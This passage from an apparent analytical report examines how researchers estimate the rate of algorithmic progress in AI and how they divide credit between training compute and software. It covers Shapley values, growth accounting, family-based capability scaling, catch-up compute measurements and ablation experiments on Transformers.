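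The factor of nine also assumes that β_year stays the same when β is raised, but the bias that distorted β would have distorted β_year too. In Whitfill's simplified version, where data is the only input, the yearly fall in the logarithm of the loss equals β times the growth rate of data, plus β_year. The regression estimates this total well, so a higher β requires a lower β_year. With datasets growing about 2.5-fold a year, raising β from 0.04 to 0.37 would lower β_year from about 0.04 to about −0.26, meaning that software got worse every year. Correlation between data and algorithm quality therefore can't explain the whole gap between the exponents.

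The same arithmetic also shows that the estimate is fragile, because raising β from 0.04 to only 0.075 would make estimated progress nine times slower. The comparison with experiments is therefore a poor guide to the size of the bias, but Whitfill is right that a moderate bias could remove most of the estimated progress.

Whitfill also found an error in the code of the 2024 study. According to Ho, it did not change the numbers very much.

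### Ho's estimate in 2026

Ho accepted the main criticism. In his February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, he called the assumption of equal labs clearly false and Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper. Yet his best guess for software progress has gone up, to about tenfold a year, with an 80% credible interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. That is a halving time of 3.6 months, with a range of about 2 to 12 months. He adds that his guess might be different on another day.

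The new guess is higher partly because it covers all training compute, including the reinforcement learning that produced reasoning models, while the 2024 study measured only pretraining. In his survey of the evidence, Ho puts the gain from early reasoning models at roughly tenfold on some science and mathematics benchmarks. Too little public data exists on compute for training after pretraining to estimate a yearly rate, so his overall figure is a judgment rather than a regression result.

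He also relies on agreement between studies. The main estimates in his survey range from about 3-fold to 20-fold a year, and he doubts that several approaches would all point to rapid progress by coincidence. This agreement gives some protection against a mistake in any one formula, but much less against the bias Whitfill described, because all these studies draw on records of models whose developers chose how much compute to use.

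Ho's most concrete example compares GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025. The two used about the same amount of training compute, but the newer one does substantially better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, so compute alone cannot explain the difference. To turn the difference into a rate, Ho needs to estimate how much GPT-3's score would have improved with more compute. He bases this estimate on other GPT models, but their software also varied. The result is 2-fold to 5-fold a year, which is within his interval but well below his central guess.

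On the other hand, Ho thinks developers may tune their models to do well on benchmarks in ways that don't carry over to real use. He lowers his estimate only slightly for this, since models do generalise to some extent. He is also uneasy about what tenfold progress a year implies over longer periods. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the newer model should be about a million times more efficient, although the two designs are not very different. Ho's explanation is that much of the gain came from better data, and that some algorithms save more compute as models grow. To the extent that the second part is right, software progress would slow if labs stopped increasing training compute, so a forecaster could not assume the tenfold rate would hold under a cap on compute.

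Such uncertainty matters for governments that want to regulate AI by monitoring large training runs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts efficiency gains at 2-fold to 6-fold a year, while *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold. As efficiency improves, regulators have to lower the amount of compute that triggers oversight, and eventually developers may be able to train dangerous models on computers too small to monitor. If training a model with a dangerous capability takes 10^25 FLOP today, three years from now it would take about 4 × 10^23 FLOP if software improves threefold a year, 10^22 at Ho's tenfold, and 5 × 10^19 at sixtyfold. If progress were as slow as Whitfill's factor of nine implies, it would still take 7 × 10^24.

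## Dividing the credit among causes that multiply each other

Better data would narrow these ranges but would not settle what percentage of AI progress to credit to compute. Compute and software multiply each other's effects, so even researchers who knew the exact effect of every driver could divide the credit in several defensible ways.

### Comparing growth rates

The simplest method is to multiply the growth rates. In a 2025 essay for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt estimated that spending on training grows about 2.6-fold a year and operations per dollar about 1.35-fold, so training compute grows about 3.5-fold a year. He guessed that software progress for useful tasks is 4.5-fold a year, which brings growth in effective compute to about 16-fold a year.

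Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so each driver's share is its logarithm divided by the total. Software's share is log 4.5 / log 16, or about 55%. If software progress is instead threefold, as estimated from pretraining loss, its share is 47%.

The inputs have since risen. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training costs are growing 3.5-fold a year and that chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Their product, 5.2, is close to Epoch AI's measurement of fivefold annual growth in training compute since 2020. For software, the table uses Ho's best guess of tenfold, from his Epoch AI essay.

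| Driver | Growth a year, May 2025 | Share | Growth a year, late 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on training | 2.6× | 35% | 3.5× | 32% |
| Operations per dollar | 1.35× | 11% | 1.49× | 10% |
| Software | 4.5× | 55% | 10× | 58% |
| Effective compute | 16× | | 52× | |

Ho's interval for software, 2-fold to 50-fold, would put software's share of the credit between 30% and 70%. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in model capabilities, which fits the upper part of that range.

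Dividing one cause's multiplier by another's gives a different result from dividing their logarithms. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) credits data with a 12-fold gain in compute efficiency from 2019 to 2025 and models with a 3.7-fold gain, and reports that data contributed 3.24 times more. On a logarithmic scale, data contributed 1.9 times as much. If both trends continued for another six years, the gains since 2019 would be 144-fold and about 14-fold. The ratio of the multipliers would then be more than 10, while the ratio of the logarithms would still be 1.9.

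The same method can divide the credit for software progress among individual discoveries. In the first version of their 2024 paper, Ho and colleagues estimated that the Transformer was equivalent to having about 7 times as much compute, out of a total software gain of about 20,000-fold. Since log 7 / log 20,000 is about 0.2, they credited it with a fifth of the gains from algorithms.

All these percentages are shares of growth in effective compute. They are also shares of capability growth only if each doubling of effective compute adds the same amount of capability.

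### When the order of the changes matters

Suppose instead that progress means a fall in loss, and that

$$\text{loss} = (\text{compute} \times \text{software})^{-0.1}$$

Compute and software both start at 1, so the loss is 1. Compute then rises 100-fold and software improves 10-fold, which lowers the loss to 0.50. An analyst can change one driver at a time to calculate how much of the fall came from compute, but the answer depends on which changes first.

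| Order | Loss at each step | Compute's share | Software's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, then software | 1 → 0.63 → 0.50 | 74% | 26% |
| Software, then compute | 1 → 0.79 → 0.50 | 59% | 41% |
| Average | | 66% | 34% |

Both of compute's shares are correct, because they answer different causal questions. Extra compute would have produced 74% of the fall without any better software. If compute had not grown, 59% of the fall would not have happened. The shares differ because each driver achieves less once the other has already lowered the loss. For the same reason, the portions of the fall that would be missing without each driver add up to only 85% (59% for compute and 26% for software).

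The average in the last row is the Shapley value. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it in the early 1950s to divide the winnings of a group among its members. For a set *N* of *n* drivers, the credit for driver *i* is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T)\bigr]$$

*v*(*T*) is the progress from changing only the drivers in the group *T*, and the square brackets contain what driver *i* adds to that group. The fraction in front is the proportion of orders in which exactly the drivers in *T* change before *i* does. With two drivers there are two orders, so compute's credit is the average of 0.37 and 0.29, which is 0.33, or 66% of the total fall.

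Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets four fairness conditions. The credits add up to the total. Two drivers get equal credit if they always make the same difference, and a driver that never makes a difference gets none. Finally, if progress is the sum of scores on two tests, a driver's credit for the sum equals its credit on one test plus its credit on the other.

These conditions do not determine which scale to use for measuring progress. If the analyst used the logarithm of the loss in the example, compute would get 67% of the credit in either order, so the analyst would not need to average. The choice of scale makes little difference here, but it could matter more in other cases.

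### The published shares

The best-known figures come from image recognition. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) compared pairs of well-known models. For each pair, they used their fitted formula to predict how accuracy changed as they switched the date, compute and number of training images, one at a time, from the older model's values to the newer one's. They then averaged each factor's contribution over all six possible orders. Epoch AI summarised the results as roughly 45% of the improvement coming from compute, 45% from better algorithms and 10% from more data.

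The individual comparisons vary much more than this summary suggests. Algorithms get 71% of the credit for the improvement from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101, but only 25% for the improvement from ResNeXt-101 to a later model, BiT-L. Data gets nothing when both models used the same images, and up to 28% otherwise. A simple average over the eleven pairs would give about 43% to compute, 41% to algorithms and 17% to data. The pairs are not independent evidence, since they involve only six models.

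Erdil and Besiroglu checked whether the scale mattered by repeating the calculation with log-odds, which stretch out differences between scores near 0% or 100%, and the shares hardly changed. The fitted formula is less reliable, because the dataset determined the effect of data so poorly that they had to add a prior assumption that the effects were small. Without that assumption, about 5% of resampled datasets gave unrealistic values.

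Ho and colleagues applied the method to language models in 2024. They divided the credit for lower perplexity, a measure derived from the loss, among more parameters, more data and more efficient use of each. The table shows five of their twelve comparisons and combines the categories into scale and algorithms. The oldest model is a simple recurrent network, a design that LSTMs improved on.

| Older model | Newer model | Scale | Algorithms |
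|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) | LSTM (2016) | 59% | 41% |
| Recurrent network (2012) | GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |
| LSTM (2016) | GPT-3 | 89% | 11% |
| Transformer (2018) | GPT-2 | 95% | 5% |
| Transformer (2018) | Gopher | 87% | 13% |

Algorithms have a smaller share in the later comparisons, but they may not have improved more slowly. Ho and colleagues found no clear slowdown after the Transformer and think it more likely that compute grew faster. If software keeps improving threefold a year while compute growth rises from threefold to ninefold a year, software's logarithmic share falls from a half to a third.

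These figures are not directly comparable with those for images. Here, more data counts as part of scale and better data counts as better algorithms, whereas Erdil and Besiroglu gave more data a separate share. The figures also differ from the logarithmic accounting in the paper they come from, which gives compute 58%, based on the millionfold growth in compute and the 22,000-fold software gain. That calculation uses average trends for the field and divides up effective compute, while the Shapley calculation uses particular models and divides up perplexity. Both use estimates from the same regression, so they share its biases.

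The newest published shares, from the February 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, depend even more on the question being asked. In a Shapley calculation across all 809 models, compute accounts for 32% of the variation in scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Lasting differences between developers account for 14%, and shared algorithmic progress for about 7%. The remaining 47% comes from differences between individual models that the regression could not explain. Yet in the same regression, the shared progress is equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute. Its share is low because the calculation divides up differences between models, and an advance that every developer adopts at once creates few such differences.

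For the best models, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance to compute. They compare Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period in their data, with GPT-4.5, the best of the last. Training compute rose nearly 5,000-fold between them. The extra compute should have raised the score by 2.9 units on the log-odds scale, but the score rose by only 2.5 because GPT-4.5 did worse than expected from its compute, date and developer. Compute's share of the improvement is therefore more than 100%. Between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, that share would be negative, since OpenAI used less training compute for the better model.

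Greenblatt reached nearly the opposite conclusion about much the same period. He credited algorithms with most of the progress in the two years ending in May 2025, because he thought a model trained with GPT-4's compute and the latest methods would not be much worse than OpenAI's o3. But o3 is a reasoning model, and Mertens and colleagues excluded such models because they had no data on how much compute they use to answer questions. When they added ten reasoning models, compute mattered less at the frontier but was still the largest factor. Their data also end in March 2025, so their 80–90% estimate doesn't cover progress in 2026.

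### The unexplained remainder in economics

Economists faced a similar problem when they tried to explain why economies grow. Their method, growth accounting, starts from the growth rates of output (*Q*), capital (*K*) and labour (*L*):

$$g_Q = \alpha\,g_K + (1-\alpha)\,g_L + g_A$$

The weight α is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%. The last term, *g_A*, is the Solow residual. Suppose output grows 3% a year, capital 4% and labour 1%, and α is 0.3. Capital then accounts for 1.2 percentage points of growth and labour for 0.7, which leaves 1.1 for the residual.

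Robert Solow labelled the residual "technical change" in 1957, and found that it accounted for about seven-eighths of the growth in American output per hour between 1909 and 1949. Moses Abramovitz had found a similarly large residual a year earlier, and called it a "measure of our ignorance". The residual includes the effects of more than new technology, such as better-educated workers.

Solow could read α from the share of national income that went to the owners of capital, so he did not have to estimate it by regression. According to *Notes for Solow (1957)*, a set of lecture notes, this assumes that each unit of an input earns what one more unit would add to output, and that returns to scale are constant, so that doubling both inputs doubles output. AI researchers have no market price that measures how much capability an additional unit of training compute adds, so they must estimate compute's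 weight from experiments or from the record of past models.

A large residual also doesn't explain where the technology came from. As *Why Was Rate and Direction So Important?* recounts, Solow knew that technical change could depend on the economy, but his model took its growth rate as given. In AI, if research compute stopped growing, labs would probably improve their software more slowly, and some of the growth credited to software would disappear. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that growth in training compute may explain most of the measured progress in algorithms. Better software also leads to more compute, because better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that total spending on compute was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Growth accounting would count all of the resulting training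 compute as compute's contribution, including what the labs could afford only because their software had improved.

### Inputs that need each other

People often assume that if an input gets 50% of the credit, half the progress would disappear without it. Suppose a lab makes 10 units of progress in a year using research compute and researchers. The table shows three possible relationships between the two inputs.

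| Relationship | Progress with compute alone | Progress with researchers alone | Progress with both | Compute's Shapley share | Progress lost without compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each is useless alone | 0 | 0 | 10 | 50% | 10 |
| Their effects add up | 5 | 5 | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| Either is enough | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50% | 0 |

Compute gets half the credit in every row of the table, but without it the lab could lose all of its progress, half of it or none. With two inputs, the Shapley share is the average of what an input achieves alone and what the lab would lose without it. When each input is useless alone, this is the average of 0% and 100%, or half. AI research probably falls between the top two rows, since researchers without chips can still work out theory and improve code, but they can't test many ideas.

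The shares also depend on how finely the analyst divides the inputs. If the lab also cannot work without electricity, and the analyst lists it separately, compute's share falls from a half to a third, even though losing the compute would still stop all the research.

A government considering a cap on compute therefore needs an estimate of the progress that would be lost, which a share of the credit does not provide. In the example with the loss formula, compute's Shapley share is 66%, but keeping training compute at its starting level would have prevented 59% of the fall in loss. That calculation assumes that software would still have improved tenfold. If the cap also covered research compute and held the software gain to threefold, the loss would have fallen to 0.90 instead of 0.50, and the cap would have prevented about 79% of the fall.

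## Comparing models that differ in as little as possible

To predict what a cap on compute would prevent, a forecaster needs to know the effect of compute alone. A regression on the whole record estimates this effect from models that also differ in age, developer and software. Researchers can instead compare more similar models. If one developer trains several sizes of model in the same way, most of the difference between them comes from compute. If an old and a new model are equally capable and the new one took less compute, better software is the likely reason. Both approaches need fewer assumptions than the regression, but they leave very few models to compare.

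### Models trained with the same recipe

Ho and colleagues took the first approach in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They needed a measure of capability that covers several years, so they began by fitting the formula that also underlies the ECI:

$$\text{score} = \sigma\bigl(\alpha\,(C - D)\bigr)$$

*C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0% to 100%, and α sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

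The team had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and left out any model with three scores or fewer. It then searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced all the scores together. Models tested on both old and new benchmarks link the two.

The scores do not determine where the scale starts or how large its units are. Adding 1 to every capability and every difficulty changes none of the predictions. The team therefore gave WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so their predicted WinoGrande scores are 83% and 93%. The published ECI uses a different scale, on which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026, according to Epoch AI. The fitting method has also changed since the study. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a switch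 to a Bayesian model in November 2026.

The fit does not use release dates or training compute. If the capability scores were built on an assumed relationship with compute, they could not provide independent evidence about that relationship.

The next step relates capability to training compute *F*:

$$C = k \ln F + b$$

Here *k* is the effect of compute, and *b* now stands for the quality of a model's software. Models from one family share their algorithms and data, so they should have the same *b*, and the slope of capability against log compute gives *k*. Ho and colleagues had enough data to estimate this for three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. The average *k* was 0.168, so ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 units of capability.

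With *k* known, subtracting *k* ln *F* from any model's capability gives its *b*. Among the most capable models at each date, *b* rose by 0.297 units a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

$$\exp\left(\frac{0.297}{0.168}\right) \approx 6$$

The arbitrary units of the scale do not affect this result, because stretching the scale would multiply both numbers by the same amount.

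The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year. Subtracting software's 0.30 leaves 0.25 for compute. With *k* at 0.168, that implies compute grew about 4.5-fold a year, close to the fivefold growth that Epoch AI measured. But the estimates of *k* differ across the three families.

| Family used to estimate *k* | *k* | Yearly rise in *b* | Yearly fall in compute needed | 95% interval |
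|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× | 2× to 10× |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× | 1× to 10× |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× | 7× to 50× |

A *k* that is 40% lower raises the estimate of progress from fourfold to twentyfold, because it attributes more of the trend to software and also makes each unit of capability equivalent to more compute. Ho and colleagues do not know why the slope is so much flatter for Llama 3.1. They trust that family less than the other two, but had no strong reason to drop it.

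Even models within a family differ in more than compute. Meta trained every size of Llama 2 on the same amount of text, so the smallest model got far more text per parameter than the largest. The small models are cheap to run, but a larger model trained on less text would have performed better for the same training compute. Because the small models are weaker than their compute allows, the measured slope of performance against compute is too steep, which makes software progress look slower than it is. Nobody has measured how large this error is.

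Ho and colleagues also tried several other methods.

| Method | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|
| *k* from the three Llama families | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Distilled models and the Qwen 2.5 family added | 5× | 2× to 40× |
| Llama *k*, but following the models with the best software instead of the most capable ones | 9× | 3× to 40× |
| *k* from all models with known compute | 2.7× | 1.1× to 6.5× |
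| Regression on compute and date | 20× | 7× to 40× |
| Least compute for a given capability | 10× | 2× to 400× |

The fourth and fifth rows show the effect of collinearity. A single line through all the models gives a *k* of 0.22, which is probably too high because it includes the effect of newer software. When the team added the release date to the regression, they attributed much more of the progress to software. The twentyfold estimate implies a *k* of only about 0.12. The family comparison falls between the two and is the best justified, but its slopes are estimated from just 12 models from one company.

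### Less compute for the same capability

The second approach, which needs no estimate of *k*, is to fix a target level of performance, as Hernandez and Brown did with AlexNet, and follow the models that reach it with less compute than any earlier model. Aaron Scher did this in 2025 for language models released since 2023.

This method measures what Scher calls catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed for an *existing* capability falls. Frontier progress is how quickly better software raises the capability of the best models. To express frontier progress as a saving in compute, a researcher must estimate how much compute the old methods would have needed to reach the new capability, and usually nobody has tried to reach it that way. Catch-up may well be faster, because later developers can train on the first model's outputs and know from the start that the goal is achievable.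 A government worried about small groups building dangerous models needs the catch-up rate, while a forecaster estimating how far AI researchers could improve the best models with a fixed stock of chips needs the frontier rate.

Scher took compute figures from Epoch AI and capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. He set thresholds five points apart on the index and, for each one, fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The results varied enormously between thresholds.

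| Score to reach | Record-setting models | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 9× |
| 25 | 7 | 210× |
| 40 | 6 | 16× |
| 45 | 6 | 30,000× |
| 50 | 2 | 2× |

The median across the thresholds was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by Scher's confidence in each threshold was about 60-fold. Epoch AI quotes his overall judgment as 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

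One critic objected that the method exaggerates progress when the first model to reach a threshold was inefficient. For example, xAI's Grok 3 was the first to reach 45 points, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about a week later with far less compute. The field's software had not improved that much in a week. Scher repeated the analysis without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, the other such model. The weighted average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. Scher and the critic disagreed more about the method than about the likely rate, since the critic's forecast for one threshold over the following year implied a 13-fold fall, compared with Scher's 20-fold.

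Ho and colleagues had already tried much the same method (last row of the table of alternatives above). They grouped models into capability bands 0.3 units wide and found threefold progress a year in the band from 0.9 to 1.2, but 400-fold in the band from 1.2 to 1.5. They considered the method too unreliable for their main estimate. Scher replied that a slope estimated from three families is hardly more reliable. His criticism is fair, but grouping models into bands is still just as imprecise.

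The worst estimates come from comparing models released close together. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with about a fifth of the training compute. If better software reduced the compute needed by a factor of five every month, it would reduce it by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year. Ho and colleagues give this example as a warning. A more likely explanation is that OpenAI's software was already better than xAI's when Grok 4 came out.

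The size of the error depends on the time between the two models. If the newer model's developer has software that is *r* times as efficient as its rival's, and the models come out *t* years apart, the apparent yearly saving is the true one multiplied by

$$r^{1/t}$$

Suppose software really improves threefold a year and *r* is 5. Comparing two models released a month apart would then give an estimate of 730-million-fold progress a year. The estimate would be 15-fold if the models were released a year apart, and 4.1-fold if they were released five years apart, which is not far from the true rate.

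Comparing GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b is useful because the two models used about the same training compute and came out five years apart. Over that gap, even a fivefold error in the compute of one model would change the yearly rate of progress by a factor of only about 1.4. Epoch AI's result of 2-fold to 5-fold a year means that GPT-3's methods would have needed somewhere between 40 and 4,000 times as much compute to match the newer model.

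But these two models differ in nearly everything except their compute. GPT-3 uses all of its 175 billion parameters for every token, while gpt-oss-20b has 20.9 billion and uses only 3.6 billion at a time, according to OpenAI's documentation, *gpt oss*. Equal compute therefore implies that gpt-oss-20b was trained on nearly 50 times as much text. It can also reason at length before it answers, while Epoch AI estimated the value of extra compute from GPT models that do not reason. So the comparison gives a reasonable total for five years of software progress but doesn't show which changes produced it.

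### Distillation and training for the test

Distillation makes software progress at the frontier look faster than it is, because a small model's compute figure leaves out the compute used to train the larger model it learned from. But distillation does save compute for a developer that can already use the larger model's outputs, so Scher counts distilled models when measuring catch-up.

Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main analysis. Including them lowered the estimate slightly, from sixfold to fivefold, although one would expect it to rise. This is only mildly reassuring, because labs often do not disclose whether they distilled a model. Ho and colleagues think even OpenAI's o3, among the best models of its time, may have learned partly from GPT-4.5. Many developers also train on text written by other models, and outsiders cannot tell how much.

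Models can differ greatly in efficiency even without distillation. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* compares three families of models from 2021 and 2023, each trained with a fixed recipe and without synthetic data. DeepMind's Gopher and the two newer families, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, differed more than tenfold in the compute they needed to reach the same score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a short passage. An analyst who compared single models from different families could mistake this difference in recipes for progress over time, or miss real progress because of it.

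Training aimed at benchmarks also makes progress look faster, if developers do more of it over time. Ho and colleagues tested for this by dividing benchmarks created since 2024 according to whether a leading lab had reported its own score on them. A lab has more reason to train for a benchmark if it reports its score. Models appeared only 0.12 units more capable on the benchmarks with lab-reported scores, and random divisions often produced gaps nearly as large.

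Even so, a gap of 0.12 units is equivalent to about a doubling of compute when *k* is 0.168. If the gap was real and built up evenly over two years, it would lower the estimate of software progress from sixfold a year to about fourfold. The test could also miss some of the effect, since training for one coding benchmark probably helps on others that no lab reports. Scher's estimates are more exposed to this problem because the index he used gives a lot of weight to tasks that require a model to use software tools, and two years earlier hardly anybody was training models to do that.

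### Compute that the figures leave out or get wrong

Most published compute figures cover only pretraining. Newer models have had much more reinforcement learning, so the figures understate their compute more than that of older models, which makes software progress look faster. If a new model's reinforcement learning took as much compute as its pretraining, its total compute would be twice the published figure, and sixfold progress measured over one year would really be threefold. Scher guessed that reinforcement learning added less than 10% to the compute of most models he studied, though he knew Grok 4 was an exception.

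The missing compute can greatly affect capability. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130 and 140 on the company's internal capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

Compute used to answer questions is missing too. Scher checked his results by comparing two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, released seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, used about a tenth of the training compute of Qwen2.5-72B and did better. But it wrote so much more text while reasoning that it cost more to use. Some of the apparent saving in training was therefore cost shifted from the developer to the user.

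Errors in the training figures particularly affect the method that looks for the least compute. If outsiders overestimate one model's compute and underestimate another's by the same factor, the errors don't cancel, because the model with the underestimate is more likely to set a record. An early version of Scher's analysis gave about 200-fold progress a year, largely because of wrong figures for two small models. This is less of a problem for the Llama families, because Meta published enough about their training to calculate the compute fairly well.

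Our World in Data reported in December 2026 that about half of the 1,102 notable models in Epoch AI's database, including many of the newest leading ones, lack a compute estimate. The highest estimate was about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, for GPT-6 Astra, and none of the seven models with the highest estimates came from Anthropic.

Two days later, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. He wrote that public estimates had typically been too high. His colleague Sam McCandlish added that some of the models had used much less, and that Anthropic had decided to publish this despite the harm to its competitive position, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The figure includes reinforcement learning, as *backslashN's Shortform* (2026)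 pointed out on the forum LessWrong. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov wrote that he had guessed 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the initial training of Claude Opus 4 models, some of which now appear to have used less than a third of that. He also noted that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more than 10^26 FLOP, because the disclosure covers only "most" models.

Overestimates of recent compute make software progress look slower than it is, the opposite of the errors described so far. If outsiders overestimated a new model's compute by a factor of three but had the right figure for a model from a year earlier, apparent sixfold progress over that year would really be 18-fold. If the two models were three years apart, the same error would turn an apparent sixfold a year into about ninefold a year. But if outsiders had always overestimated by a factor of three, the errors would cancel and the rate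 would not change. Kaplan's disclosure covers only 2026, so it shows that the level of the estimates was wrong but can't be used to work out the error in the trend.

For regulation, the amount of training compute matters by itself. McCandlish argued that a rule covering only models above 10^26 FLOP would miss some capable ones. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers, which it expects would affect it more than most of its competitors.

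The slopes from the Llama families allow a rough check of Kaplan's conclusion that algorithmic progress has dominated in recent years. Outside estimates put the training compute of GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A frontier Claude model trained with 10^26 FLOP three years later would have used five times as much. With *k* at 0.168, five times the compute adds 0.27 units of capability, while three years at the usual pace add about 1.65. Compute would account for about 16% of the improvement. The figure is 12% with the lowest *k* in the study and 21% with the highest, so the disagreement over *k* hardly matters when compute has grown so little. The rest would include better data, reinforcement learning methods and longer reasoning, as well as better algorithms in the narrow sense. The calculation assumes that extra compute adds as much capability with 2026 software as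 it did with Llama's.

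## When the value of an algorithm depends on the amount of compute

Newer software may also make each extra unit of compute more valuable, in which case compute and software are not separate causes. An innovation is scale-dependent if its compute-equivalent gain changes with the amount of training compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example in which a new design is worth a 1.1-fold increase in compute for a training run of 10^20 FLOP, but a 4-fold increase for a run of 10^25 FLOP. The rise from 1.1 to 4 requires both the design and the larger run, so an analyst can't credit it to either one alone.

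Ho and colleagues model capability as *k* ln *F* + *b*, where *F* is compute, and assume that better software raises only *b*. A scale-dependent innovation raises *k*, so it helps a large model more than a small one. To test their assumption, they would have had to measure how fast capability rises at several fixed amounts of compute, which they left for future work.

### Removing one part at a time

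In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach, Alex Fogelson and colleagues at MIT tested the assumption with experiments. They wanted to find which discoveries produced the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated by regression. They took a small modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one part at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

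| Newer part | Gain over the older part |
|---|---|
| Activation function (SwiGLU instead of GeLU) | 1.17× |
| Method of encoding word order (rotary instead of sinusoidal) | 1.44× |
| Normalising numbers before each layer instead of after it | 1.87× |
| Simpler normalisation formula (RMSNorm) | 1.09× |
| Schedule for changing the learning rate during training | under 1.05× |
| Optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters (AdamW instead of SGD) | 1.67× |

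If these gains multiplied, all the changes except the optimizer would together make the Transformer 3.55 times as efficient. But when the team built a "retro" Transformer with all of those older parts, the modern one was only 1.33 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains also overestimated the modern Transformer's advantage over an LSTM, predicting 21.7-fold when the measured advantage was 7.9-fold.

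Gundlach and colleagues suggest an analogy with cars. A Model T engine would probably run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts no longer suit it. Someone who tested each old part in a modern car would therefore overestimate how much each new part had improved cars. The size of this effect in Transformers is less certain. The team got the figure of 1.33 by fitting curves to many training runs, but when they compared individual runs instead, they got 2.7, which is much closer to 3.55.

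The team took estimates from other studies for the gains that they could not easily test: 2-fold for the mixture-of-experts design, 3-fold for better datasets and 1.6-fold for better ways of dividing text into tokens. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, whereas a "dense" model uses all of them. Multiplying these three estimates by the measured 7.9-fold gain gives about 76-fold, which is 290 times less than the regression's total.

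An earlier project also found only modest gains in small models. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) reports that his group at the University of Chicago tested three popular improvements on a model with about 165 million parameters and found a combined gain of about 3.5-fold. From published work, the group estimated that the Transformer gave a 10-fold to 50-fold gain at large scale. Josephson attributes perhaps 99% of the historical gains to innovations that need a lot of compute.

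A reader commenting on *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* on the forum LessWrong objected that its experiments provided no evidence about scale dependence. Multi-query attention was the only innovation tested that the researchers had classified as needing a lot of compute. It is meant to make finished models more efficient to run, but the experiments measured training efficiency, which it would not be expected to improve at any scale. The objection is right, since testing for scale dependence requires making the same comparison at several scales.

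### Comparing LSTMs and Transformers as they grow

Gundlach's team did this by training LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, from about 1.6 million parameters to 20 million for the LSTMs and 29 million for the Transformers. All the models learned from the same collection of web text. For each type, the team fitted a curve relating the loss to training compute *C*:

$$L = 1.9 + \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

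The 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that no model can avoid. The exponent α was 0.067 for LSTMs, 0.089 for retro Transformers and 0.093 for modern ones, so Transformers improve faster than LSTMs as compute grows.

This small difference compounds as compute grows. When a retro Transformer's compute rises 10-fold, an LSTM's must rise 10^(0.089/0.067), or about 21-fold, to match it. The Transformer's advantage therefore roughly doubles with every 10-fold increase in compute. On the fitted curves, it is about 6-fold at 10^15 FLOP, 30-fold at 10^17, and 1,300-fold at 1.3 × 10^22, the team's figure for the largest training runs of 2023.

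Part of that 1,300-fold gain comes from the Chinchilla correction. Under the rule that many developers had followed since 2020, a lab with 10 times the compute would make its model 5.4 times as large and train it on 1.9 times as much text. Under the Chinchilla formula, it would make the model only 2.8 times as large and use 3.5 times as much text. The team calculated the benefit from the formula instead of training models under both rules. The correction gives no gain at 10^19 FLOP, a 1.2-fold gain at 10^20 and a 3.7-fold gain at 1.3 × 10^22. At 10^25 the gain would be more than 40-fold, but this is hypothetical because labs had abandoned the old rule by the time they used that much compute.

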